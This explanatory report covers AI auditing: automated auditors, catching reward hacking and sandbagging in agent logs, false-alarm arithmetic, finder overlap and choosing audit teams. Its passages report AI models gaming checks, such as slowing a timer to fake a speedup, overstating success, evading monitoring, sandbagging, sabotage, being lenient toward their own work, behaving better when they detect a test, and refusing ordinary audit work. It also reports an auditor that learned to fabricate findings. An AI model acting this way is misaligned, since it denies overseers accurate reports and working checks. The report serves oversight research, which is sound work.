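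Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. In another test, the researchers hid instructions in a project's files that led models to write insecure code. In one version of that test, models were five times more likely to approve the code when they reviewed it as their own earlier work. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

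Telling a model who had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. Panickssery and colleagues had found a larger effect in one of their two sets of articles, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own. The two studies used different tasks and models, so their results don't contradict each other. But removing the author's name is unlikely to solve the problem.

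A developer can mostly avoid the leniency by starting a new conversation for the review, which is easy. But a new conversation won't supply knowledge the model lacks, and Tsui's results for natural mistakes suggest that this may be the larger problem. A model from another company might catch more of those mistakes if it makes different ones itself.

Developers can also overlook a model's leniency toward its own work if they test it as a reviewer on a fixed set of examples. Khullar and colleagues found much less leniency, and often none, when models rated work by people or other models. A reviewer could therefore do very well in such a test and worse on its own code. It is less clear how faithfully a model audits a different model from the same company, but Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models favoured output from related models, which is a reason for caution.

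### How an automated auditor works

An automated auditor is a language model that starts with a concern, such as whether another model hides its mistakes from users, and invents a situation that might reveal the behaviour. For example, it might tell the model under test that it is a programming assistant, let it delete a file by accident and then ask, as the user, where the file went. After reading the answer, it asks follow-up questions or changes the scenario and tries again. A model then scores the transcripts for signs of the behaviour, so people can review the worst ones first.

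Anthropic described AI auditing agents in 2025. The same year it released Petri, an open-source tool that gives the auditor ways to probe a model and a library of opening scenarios. A small team can use such a tool to test hundreds of situations it would not have had time to write by hand.

Anthropic explains that Petri's auditor has to make up the instructions, tools and code it shows the model, and that a capable model can spot signs that it is being tested. If the model then behaves better, the audit will underestimate the risk.

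Results also depend on what the auditor has read. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compared auditors that were given different background material before testing models for reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task). Auditors elicited more reward hacking after seeing transcripts from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of cheating on impossible tasks. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of this increase, while giving auditors a codebase reduced the cheating they elicited. In a second test, which described reward hacking in different terms, only the reduction from the codebase recurred. Two models' scores are therefore hard to compare unless their auditors had the same material.

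Automated auditors have more trouble with models trained to resist them. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites AuditBench, a set of such models on which the auditing systems that companies use largely failed.

Rosu and Wang tried to train a better auditor, but their first two attempts went wrong. They first rewarded a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for producing transcripts that looked concerning, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings and pressure models into confessions. They then rewarded it for identifying a behaviour they had planted through hidden instructions. It became aggressive and manipulative, and learned to announce conclusions it had not established. The factories' auditors in Gujarat had the opposite incentive and reported too little pollution.

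The version that worked best learned from comparisons in which a judge chose the better of two audits of the same model in the same situation. Half of the training cases had no planted behaviour, so the auditor learned that finding nothing could be the right result. It came to rely on controlled experiments, changing one detail at a time to see how the model responded. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms about models without planted behaviour. It also did well on AuditBench's models, whose unwanted behaviours came from training rather than instructions.

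### Catching cheats in the logs

An AI auditor can also read logs of work that agents have already done. It doesn't have to invent a situation, but it has to find the few bad logs among a very large number of harmless ones.

METR (2025) built a set of 10,919 logs to measure how well models work as auditors. The logs came from 21 models working on software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand, including 1,014 harmless ones. They used methods such as searching for keywords and suspiciously good scores, and found 103 logs of genuine reward hacking.

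METR found no natural examples of the worst kinds of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. It therefore told a model to sabotage its tasks, then had another model remove any mention of those instructions from the first model's reasoning.

The auditors read each log in pieces and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms. METR chose a threshold at which auditors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless logs, which was about as many as its staff could check. At that threshold, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

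AI auditors also made some surprising mistakes. One agent was supposed to make a program faster, but instead slowed down the clock that timed it, so that the program appeared to run 1,000 times faster. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the log of this run a suspicion score of 0 and praised the agent's legitimate improvements.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's test with its original instructions, using GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. They added logs of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to do the audit, a practical drawback that human auditors seldom have.

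The strongest auditors in Hall and Thompson's study caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, with false alarms at 5%. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking at 98%. The increase from 87% is odd because GPT-5 had also been METR's best auditor overall, but the difference amounts to about a dozen logs or fewer, since there were at most 103 genuine examples.

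### When misbehaviour is rare

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but it applies to every harmless log, and most logs are harmless. If *p* is the share of logs with misbehaviour, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is:

*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

METR warns that its collection can't be used to estimate *p*, because its staff went looking for bad logs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) is a better guide. In 8,600 real programming sessions, agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. The table shows what an auditor with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag in 100,000 logs.

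| Share of logs with misbehaviour | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Flags to check per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% | 1.5 |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% | 52 |

OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. An auditor with the rates in the table would produce that ratio if about 3% of logs contained misbehaviour.

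If 0.1% of logs contain a real case, someone reading logs at random would have to read about 1,000 to find one. Checking 52 flags is much less work, even though all but one are false alarms. If each flag takes 15 minutes, finding a real case takes 13 hours of staff time. A company would probably spend that time to catch an agent breaking into another company's servers, but not to catch one that exaggerated its progress.

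But if the company automatically shut down every agent the auditor flagged, at 0.1% it would stop about 51 harmless agents for each bad one.

If only 0.1% of logs contain a real problem, an auditor needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.1% for most of its flags to be correct. METR's reviewed logs are too few to confirm such a rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the auditor would be expected to raise about one false alarm on the 1,014 harmless logs, and even zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

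Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where a company must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. When misbehaviour is rare, however, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the auditor flags 6.86% of logs, the rates above imply that 2% contain misbehaviour. But if the false-alarm rate is really 4%, the share is about 3%, and if it is 6%, the share is about 1%. The estimate is therefore useful for rare misbehaviour only if people also check a sample of the flagged logs.

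### Misbehaviour that is harder to see

METR's sandbagging examples were often obvious because the model wrote down what it was doing. Hiding the model's reasoning from the auditors made them worse at catching sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code.

Subtle sabotage is much harder to catch. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors spent 90 minutes on each case and estimated the chance of sabotage. The median estimate was 54% for sabotaged work and 40% for honest work. At a threshold that caught 51% of the sabotage, they also flagged 31% of the honest work. If 1% of projects involved sabotage, only about 1.6% of the projects flagged at that threshold would be sabotaged, hardly better than choosing at random. A lower threshold caught 82% of the sabotage but flagged 73%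 of the honest work.

Some misbehaviour doesn't show in any single log. For example, a user could split a harmful project into 20 requests that each look innocent. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that auditors who judge one log at a time miss such cases, and that simply giving an AI agent the whole collection doesn't work well when the collection is large.

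### What people and machines each find

In 2022 Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions for another, and used a program trained to detect offensive text to check the replies. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies, but called the method one of many tools that developers would need. The method could find only what the program had been trained to detect. Crowdworkers paid by Anthropic that year also drew out subtler failures, such as replies that helped with lying and cheating.

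Newer comparisons mostly concern reading rather than attacking, and they suggest AI auditors do best when misbehaviour leaves a visible pattern. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that looked for reward hacking in versions of a model saved at different stages of training. In three successful cases, the agent surveyed all the versions, found a suspicious pattern and narrowed down when the pattern began. These cases mostly involved particular words, structures or templates. The paper suggests that subtler cheating may still need human auditors.

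Using other methods, METR's staff found a few obvious examples of reward hacking that its AI auditors had missed. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that AI auditors have helped researchers find unsolvable tasks in benchmarks. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, however, the engineers judged more tasks broken than the agents did.

These comparisons are biased towards people, because human judgements usually serve as the answer key. If an AI auditor notices cheating that METR's reviewers overlooked, the test counts that as a false alarm. METR excluded from its test 8,229 logs that it had presumed harmless and not reviewed, and it estimates that about 6% of them, or nearly 500, are mislabelled. Learning what AI auditors find that people miss would require a second, more careful reading of the auditors' apparent false alarms.

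## How overlap between finders decides what a team catches

An AI auditor can add a lot to the work of a company's human reviewers if it misses different flaws than they do, but it adds little if it misses the same ones, even if its detection rate is high. The same is true of any two finders, and a short calculation shows how much the second one adds.

### The formula

Suppose finders A and B search the same system separately and then pool their lists. For a particular flaw, A has a chance *p* of detecting it and B has a chance *q*. Both chances vary from flaw to flaw. If neither finder influences the other, the chance that both miss that flaw is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a correction called the covariance, so averaging over all the flaws gives:

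share both miss = (1 − mean *p*)(1 − mean *q*) + Cov(*p*, *q*)

The covariance is the average, over all the flaws, of *p* minus A's average multiplied by *q* minus B's average. It is positive if the flaws that are easy for A also tend to be easy for B, and negative if they tend to be hard for B.

Suppose half of a chatbot's flaws are medical errors and half are problems with everyday use. A specialist finds 90% of the medical errors and 10% of the everyday problems. A crowd finds 20% and 60%. Overall, the specialist finds 50% of the flaws and the crowd finds 40%, so the crowd looks like the weaker choice.

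| Pair | Medical errors caught | Everyday problems caught | All flaws caught | Prediction from averages alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 99% | 19% | 59% | 75% |
| Two crowds | 36% | 84% | 60% | 64% |
| One of each | 92% | 64% | 78% | 70% |

On medical errors, the specialist is 40 percentage points above her average and the crowd is 20 points below its own. On everyday problems, she is 40 points below her average and the crowd is 20 points above its own. The covariance is therefore −0.08, and the mixed pair misses 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.22, or 22% of the flaws.

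With two finders of the same kind, the covariance becomes the variance of *p*, or how much the finder's success varies between flaws. Variance is never negative, so a second finder of the same kind never does better than the averages predict and usually does worse. Two crowds catch slightly more than two specialists because the crowds' variance is only 0.04, while the specialists' is 0.16.

These figures apply only if the company follows up every flaw that either finder reports. Some managers might prefer to act only on flaws that both report, to reduce false alarms. The share of flaws that both find is mean *p* × mean *q* + Cov(*p*, *q*), which is 12% for the mixed pair. The more two finders complement each other, the more real flaws a company misses by waiting for them to agree.

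### Programs that fail together

The formula comes from research on how to keep software running when it contains mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978. The method works best if the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input doesn't make another's more likely.

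Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even if teams never speak to each other, their programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard to handle. Otherwise, the probability that two programs fail together exceeds what independence would predict by the variance in difficulty across inputs. For example, landing a plane in turbulent wind is harder to program than level flight in calm air. If one team's program fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so the other teams' programs are more likely to fail on it too.

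Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a large test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

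The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. Four programmers compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which works in theory but gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others.

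Knight and Leveson tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded that using multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using multiple versions improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much.

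The Shape of Code notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than 27 students' programs did. Similarly, running the same AI auditor ten times helps with flaws that it sometimes catches, but not with those it never recognises.

### Checking code and testing it

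*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) models teams that use different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so two teams' versions of a program could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program.

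Littlewood and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling. Researchers had planted eight faults, all taken from real projects, in each of two programs, and students trained in either code checking or testing looked for them. The results covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. In one case, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed the fault, while in another, 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed it. Littlewood's team used such rates to calculate what share of the faults each possible pair would miss.

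| Pair | Missed in program 1 | Missed in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, predicted from averages alone | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, although checkers were better than testers on average. In program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, so a mixed pair can do best even when its members' strengths overlap a little. No one in the experiment actually worked in a pair. If the members of a pair had talked or read each other's reports, they might have looked in the same places and found less.

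Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if a pair of one kind of finder does as well as a pair of another kind, a mixed pair does better than either, unless both kinds are equally likely to find any given flaw. When one kind is clearly better, a mixed pair may do worse than two finders of that kind. In the railway data, testers were good at finding faults in the labels for train routes, which made up a quarter of all faults. If these were half of a new program's faults, two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%. That is nearly a tie, and the calculation favors the two testers because it treats all faults of one type as equally hard to find.

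The choice also depends on how much harm each flaw does, and the same mathematics works if we weight each flaw by its harm. Suppose medical errors cause 90% of the harm in the chatbot example. Two specialists would then catch flaws responsible for 91% of the harm, slightly more than the mixed pair's 89%, but they would leave most of the everyday problems for users to find.

### What larger teams find

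Nielsen's experiment with the telephone bank shows how much overlap can reduce what a larger team finds. He simulated teams by choosing people at random and counting a problem as found if any of them had listed it. A novice found 22% of the problems on average. If every problem were equally hard, five novices would miss 0.78⁵, or 29%, of the problems and find 71%, but they found only 51%.

| Team | Expected if all problems were equally hard | Found |
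|---|---|---|
| Five novices | 71% | 51% |
| Three usability specialists | 79% | 74% |
| Five usability specialists | 93% | 87% |
| Two double specialists | 84% | 81% |
| Three double specialists | 94% | 90% |

Overlap reduced the novices' combined total most because they kept finding the same few obvious problems. None of them noticed, for example, that the system used both "press" and "enter" for the same action. If we use the rate at which novices found each problem instead of their 22% average, the predicted total for five novices is 49%, close to the actual result.

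It took fourteen novices to find just over 75% of the problems, while two double specialists found 81%.

Replacing one of the double specialists with one of Nielsen's novices for the sake of variety would have made the team worse, because the double specialists had a higher detection rate on all 16 problems. Replacing a stronger finder with a weaker one is worthwhile only if the weaker one finds some problems more often. Users of an AI system may well meet this condition.

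### Giving inspectors different jobs

A company may be able to reduce overlap by giving similar people different instructions. Zhang, Basili and Shneiderman tested this in *Perspective-based Usability Inspection* with 24 professionals at a government organisation, who inspected two versions of an online form. Half worked from the same general list of design principles. Each of the others took the perspective of a beginner, an experienced user, or someone trying to prevent and repair mistakes, and followed questions and a procedure written for that perspective.

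Zhang and colleagues then pooled the results into teams of three. On the first form, teams with the general list found 21.8% of the known problems, and teams with one person per perspective found 27.7%. On the second form, the figures were 24.1% and 32.8%. Using perspectives therefore increased the number of problems found by about 30%.

Most of the benefit probably came from inspectors each finding more because they had a clearer job, rather than from less overlap between them. Less overlap seems plausible because, on the second form, inspectors with perspectives found 49 of the 61 known problems, but only six of these came up from all three perspectives. However, inspectors with a perspective also found more individually, about 10% of the problems on the first form and 13% on the second, compared with 8% and 9% for inspectors with the general list. If everyone's finds had been unrelated,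 those rates alone would have raised a team's total from 23% to 28% on the first form and from 26% to 35% on the second, which is about as large as the improvement Zhang and colleagues measured.

The evidence for any benefit is also fairly weak. When Zhang and colleagues compared the 12 people who had perspectives with every other possible team of 12, the p-values were 0.097 for the first form and 0.045 for the second. The group with the general list had more programmers and fewer cognitive researchers. Almost nobody looked at the instructions again when they moved on to the second form.

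Inspectors who took the beginner's or error-handling perspective were much better at finding the problems they were looking for. On the first form, those who concentrated on errors found 34% of the error-handling problems, while those with the general list found 14%. The experienced user's perspective made no clear difference, perhaps because the inspectors were already experienced users. An AI company could likewise tell one tester to look for invented references and another to act as a confused beginner, instead of asking both to look for any kind of problem.

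### Estimating what everyone missed

These detection rates are all shares of the known problems, but the overlap between two finders can be used to estimate how many problems are still unknown. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one finder reports 30 flaws, another reports 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second finder caught a third of the flaws that the first had found. If she caught a third of all the others too, then her 20 flaws are a third of the total, which must be 60:

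estimated total = (first finder's flaws × second finder's flaws) ÷ shared flaws

Together the two found 40 distinct flaws, so about 20 would remain.

This works only if the covariance is zero. When the same flaws are easy for both finders, their lists overlap more than they otherwise would, and the estimate is too low. In Nielsen's experiment, two novices would find about 3.5 problems each on average and share about 1.6. The formula then gives an estimate of about seven problems in total, but there were at least 16. Two double specialists would find about 9.6 each and share 6.4, which gives an estimate of 14.

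The method can't account for flaws that neither finder can recognise. If a chatbot has 60 flaws that the two finders can recognise and 40 medical errors that they can't, they might report 30 and 20 flaws, with 10 in common. The estimate would then be 60 flaws, although the chatbot has 100.

Complementary finders cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If the chatbot in the earlier example had 100 flaws, the specialist would find 50 and the crowd would find 40, but only 12 of those would be the same. The estimate would be 167. Similarly, the low rediscovery rates for browser flaws don't prove that a huge number remain, because insiders and outsiders concentrated on different parts of the software.

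Mistakes in matching reports also affect the estimate. If staff failed to notice that five of the ten shared flaws in the first example were the same, the estimate would double to 120. This is a serious problem for AI models, because two prompts may expose the same flaw or two different ones. A company should therefore treat the result as a rough minimum if the two finders are similar, and distrust it altogether if they have very different skills or staff can't match their reports.

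### Does diversity beat ability?

The best-known claim for mixed teams is broader than any in the research on software faults. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, found that a team picked at random from a varied population of intelligent problem solvers does better than a team of the best individual performers. They reasoned that the best performers tend to resemble each other.

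Part of their evidence was a computer simulation with 2,000 positions in a circle, each assigned a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver had three step lengths, such as 1, 5 and 11, and moved forward by one of them whenever that led to a higher value. When one solver got stuck, the next member of the team continued from the same position. In one version with steps of up to 12, teams of the ten best individuals averaged 92.56, while teams of ten chosen at random averaged 94.53.

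Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, repeated the simulation to find out why. The random team's members together had all 12 possible steps in nearly half the cases and lacked more than two in only 13%, so the team could try almost everything. The values were also random, so an expert had no pattern to know about. Berger, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversität und Demokratie*, likewise argue that the simulation's best performers are not really experts.

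When Reijula and Kuorikoski added a pattern that the right steps could follow, teams of the best individuals mostly beat random teams. Random teams did slightly better only when the teams were large and the pattern required many different steps.

Hong and Page also presented a theorem about problem solvers who each sometimes get stuck but who always find the best answer when all kinds work together. A large enough random team will almost certainly include every kind. If the pool of candidates is much larger still, the team of top performers will all be copies of the single best solver, so they will get stuck in the same places.

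In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised both parts of this work. She explains that the theorem is wrong as stated, because it also requires that no two answers have the same value. Once corrected, it does little more than restate its assumptions. With six kinds of problem solver, it might compare 50 picked at random with the best 50 out of 10,000, who would all be identical copies of the best kind. An employer can't hire 50 copies of one applicant, so the theorem is little help in choosing staff.

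Thompson also repeated the simulation with teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. All of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the simulation shows a benefit of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about, rather than a benefit of diversity.

Her criticism of the theorem is convincing when it comes to hiring. Reijula and Kuorikoski accept the proof, but agree that a manager can't use a result about very large groups to decide how to trade expertise against variety in a real team. Her test of the most diverse teams is also strong evidence against Hong and Page's explanation, though it depends on their rather crude measure of diversity, which compares two people's steps position by position and counts the differences. By that measure, two people with the same three steps in a different order can count as completely different.

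Reijula and Kuorikoski still think that varied skills probably help groups solve problems, and the railway experiment shows a benefit without relying on Hong and Page's model. But ten random people are much less likely to cover everything that users ask a chatbot than to cover 12 possible steps. Reijula and Kuorikoski point out that a manager who knows which additional skills would help should choose those instead of increasing variety for its own sake. If a team of engineers is testing a medical chatbot, either a doctor or an accountant would make the team more varied, but the doctor would probably find many more of the flaws that the engineers miss.

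## Choosing an audit team, from first tests to repair

A company can choose between the doctor and the accountant without a general theory of diversity, by listing the flaws it fears and estimating who would find them. It can then work out which group to hire first and which to add, although several of the estimates will be guesses.

### A selection procedure

1. List the kinds of flaw the company fears. For each kind, estimate how many flaws there are and how much harm one would do. Past incidents and complaints provide some data for the list, but the harm scores are judgements.
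2. Write down the knowledge and access that an examiner needs to find each kind. There is fairly good evidence for this step. In Nielsen's experiment, for example, usability specialists who also knew telephone systems found 60% of the problems, compared with 41% for those who didn't.
3. Estimate what share of each kind every available group would find. The best method is to plant known flaws in a copy of the system and count how many each group catches. Without such a trial, the company has to borrow rates from other systems or guess.
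4. Choose the group that would find the most harm per dollar. This is arithmetic.
5. Recalculate for the other groups, counting only the harm that the chosen group would miss, and choose again. Stop when the money runs out or the next group isn't worth its cost.
6. Keep part of the budget for flaws that nobody listed. How much to keep is a judgement.

The gain from adding a group is a sum over all the kinds of flaw:

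gain = sum of (harm not yet found × the group's detection rate)

This calculation treats flaws of the same kind as equally hard to find. If some medical errors are much harder to find than others, two groups' findings will overlap more than the calculation predicts, as the covariance formula shows, and the company will overestimate what later groups add. It can reduce the overestimate by splitting a broad kind of flaw into narrower ones.

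The procedure also counts only the flaws found. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives developers' own reasons for using outsiders. Besides supplying missing expertise, outsiders can confirm a company's safety claims and add methods independent of its own. A company that wants customers to believe its results needs at least one examiner it doesn't control, even if its own staff would find just as many flaws.

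### A medical chatbot

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers patients' questions, using a language model it rents from another company. Its engineers have already reviewed the code and run their own tests. The company has $100,000 for further tests before release and sets aside $20,000 as a reserve. All the figures in this example are invented, including the detection rates in the last four columns.

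| Kind of flaw | Expected number | Harm points each | Total harm | AI auditor | Doctors | Patients | Red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | 5 | 10 | 50 | 20% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Worse advice for some groups | 4 | 5 | 20 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Dangerous replies to users who keep pushing | 4 | 5 | 20 | 60% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Answers that patients misunderstand | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
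| Cost of hiring | | | | $20,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

The AI auditor's cost includes the staff who check its reports. Doctors working alone would find 30 points of wrong advice and 8 points of other harm, a total of 38 points for $40,000. The next table gives the same calculation for each group, first alone and then after the company has hired other groups.

| Group | Points per $10,000, alone | After the AI auditor | After the AI auditor and doctors |
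|---|---|---|---|
| AI auditor | 16.5 | | |
| Doctors | 9.5 | 7.2 | |
| Red team | 9.3 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Patients | 9.0 | 6.3 | 5.1 |

The company should choose the AI auditor, then the doctors, then the patients. Together they cost $70,000 and would find about 67 of the 100 points. The red team looked nearly as good as the doctors at first, but it now ranks last because the AI auditor would find many of the same flaws for less money. The remaining $10,000 isn't enough to hire the red team, so it can go into the reserve.

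Choosing one group at a time can go wrong if an early, cheap choice leaves too little money for a better one. Four groups make only 15 possible teams, so the company can check them all. In this case, checking them all gives the same answer as choosing one group at a time.

But the answer depends on the guesses. If the AI auditor shares many of the chatbot's blind spots and finds only half as much as the company expected, the best team is the doctors, the patients and the red team. That team costs exactly $80,000 and would find about 65 points, while the original team would find only 56. A trial with planted flaws could reveal the overestimate before the company spent most of its money.

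Trials cannot determine the harm scores. If a manager scored wrong medical advice at 2 points per flaw instead of 10, the procedure would select the AI auditor, the patients and the red team, and the company would release a medical chatbot that no doctor had examined. The company should therefore ask a few doctors and patients to help set the scores before it chooses anyone. This takes them a few hours, and they may also name flaws that the engineers had not thought of.

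Access is straightforward for most of this team. Doctors and patients need only the version of the chatbot that customers will get, though the doctors also need time to check its sources. The AI auditor needs to send thousands of questions that differ only in details such as the patient's sex or race. Nobody on the team can inspect the model's weights or training data, because the company doesn't have them. The company can change the chatbot's instructions, filters and medical references, but it depends on the model's developer for changes to the model itself.

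The reserve is for unexpected flaws, such as the unlisted kinds of invented content that the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study noticed when they read without a checklist. The company could pay someone from outside the chosen groups, perhaps a pharmacist, to use the chatbot freely for a few days. If a fifth of the flaws in an early trial fit none of the listed kinds, a fifth of the budget is a reasonable starting reserve, though this is only a rule of thumb.

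### What changes for a frontier model

The same steps apply to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, but harm points become much less useful. Suppose a flaw that lets the model help someone make a biological weapon scores 100,000 points on the chatbot's scale. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has this flaw, the expected harm is 100 points, as much as all the chatbot's flaws together. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 10 points. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, so a developer could justify almost any team by adjusting the estimate.

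It would probably be better to set a minimum detection rate for the worst flaws and choose the cheapest team that reaches it. If the minimum is 95%, and examiners with deep access each find 75% of such flaws and miss them independently, two would find 94% and three would find 98%. If examiners with black-box access each find 10%, it would take 29 of them to reach the minimum. In practice, similar examiners miss many of the same flaws, so teams of three and 29 would both be too small. The 95% is a judgement, but other people can see it and dispute it.

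Examiners also need to see what a model can do without its safeguards, because someone who stole the model could remove them. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give models with reduced or no safeguards to the US government's testing centre. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests in classified settings, where specialists can compare a model's answers with classified information that a commercial tester could not see.

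An AI company can't cut this centre's budget, but the government can put pressure on it. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House wanted a particular model released or held back, the examiners could face pressure from their own superiors, even with none from the builder.

A frontier model can also act on its own, so testing it takes more than asking questions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Tests of agents give the model tools and long tasks, and these tests can harm outsiders, as happened at Hugging Face and in AISI's simulated network. The team therefore needs someone whose only job is to keep the model contained, a role the medical chatbot company doesn't need.

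### The order of the work

Builders and reviewers should go first. They can often repair broken code in minutes, and a doctor's time is too expensive to spend on flaws that an engineer would find anyway. Outsiders who search an unfinished system will also report problems that the builders were about to fix.

Specialists are useful briefly at the start, to say what could go wrong, and then for longer once the system gives realistic answers. Red teams need a working system too, but they should start earlier than most of the teams Ren and colleagues studied, while changes are still practical for the company.

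Outside evaluators should test the system before release, so that their findings can affect the decision to release it, and again afterwards, because the system and its uses change. Policy debates tend to focus on pre-release tests by the company or its contractors. Longpre and colleagues object that this overlooks independent outsiders, who can respond quickly when a new problem emerges.

Users and bounty hunters come last because they need a system they can use. A company can limit the damage by releasing the system to a small share of users first, but it will then learn less from complaints. Suppose a flaw appears once in 100,000 conversations and one in 50 people who encounter it would report it. If 10,000 users each hold one conversation a day, the flaw will appear about every ten days, but the company will get a report only about every 500 days. During a small release, the company should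 therefore check a sample of conversations itself instead of waiting for complaints.

After each update, the team repeats a shorter version of the cycle. The team can rerun its old prompts, including those the previous version answered well, because an update can make some answers worse.

This order rests mostly on cost and common sense, because the experiments on who finds which flaws did not vary the order of the groups. Many frontier developers have adopted something like it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists tests during training, before deployment and after deployment among the elements the developers' policies share. Early tests matter more for frontier models, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and by then the model may have written much of the company's code.

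### What leading labs do now

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how it was tested. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to whoever carried it out. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations it could map, and outsiders ran the rest. The same few outside organisations appear in many developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

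This count treats a quick benchmark and a month of expert work as equal and includes only what companies and funders disclosed, so it doesn't show that outsiders found a third of the flaws. It does give a reason to worry about overlap. If one evaluator uses the same methods on every company's model, a flaw those methods miss can go unnoticed across the industry.

OpenAI describes several ways of using outsiders. Some run their own evaluations. Others review OpenAI's methods and evidence when running the tests themselves would be impractical, and OpenAI reports closing gaps they pointed out. Specialists also probe a model directly and record their judgements in surveys. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, which tries to break a particular safeguard. The distinction is sensible, since a biologist may be able to judge how much a model knows without being good at getting past its filters.

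Some evaluators now have more freedom to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish the report without their approval. But METR acknowledges in the report that it left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell where the gaps are. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends publishing detailed reports at least every quarter and guaranteeing that developers can't block a finding.

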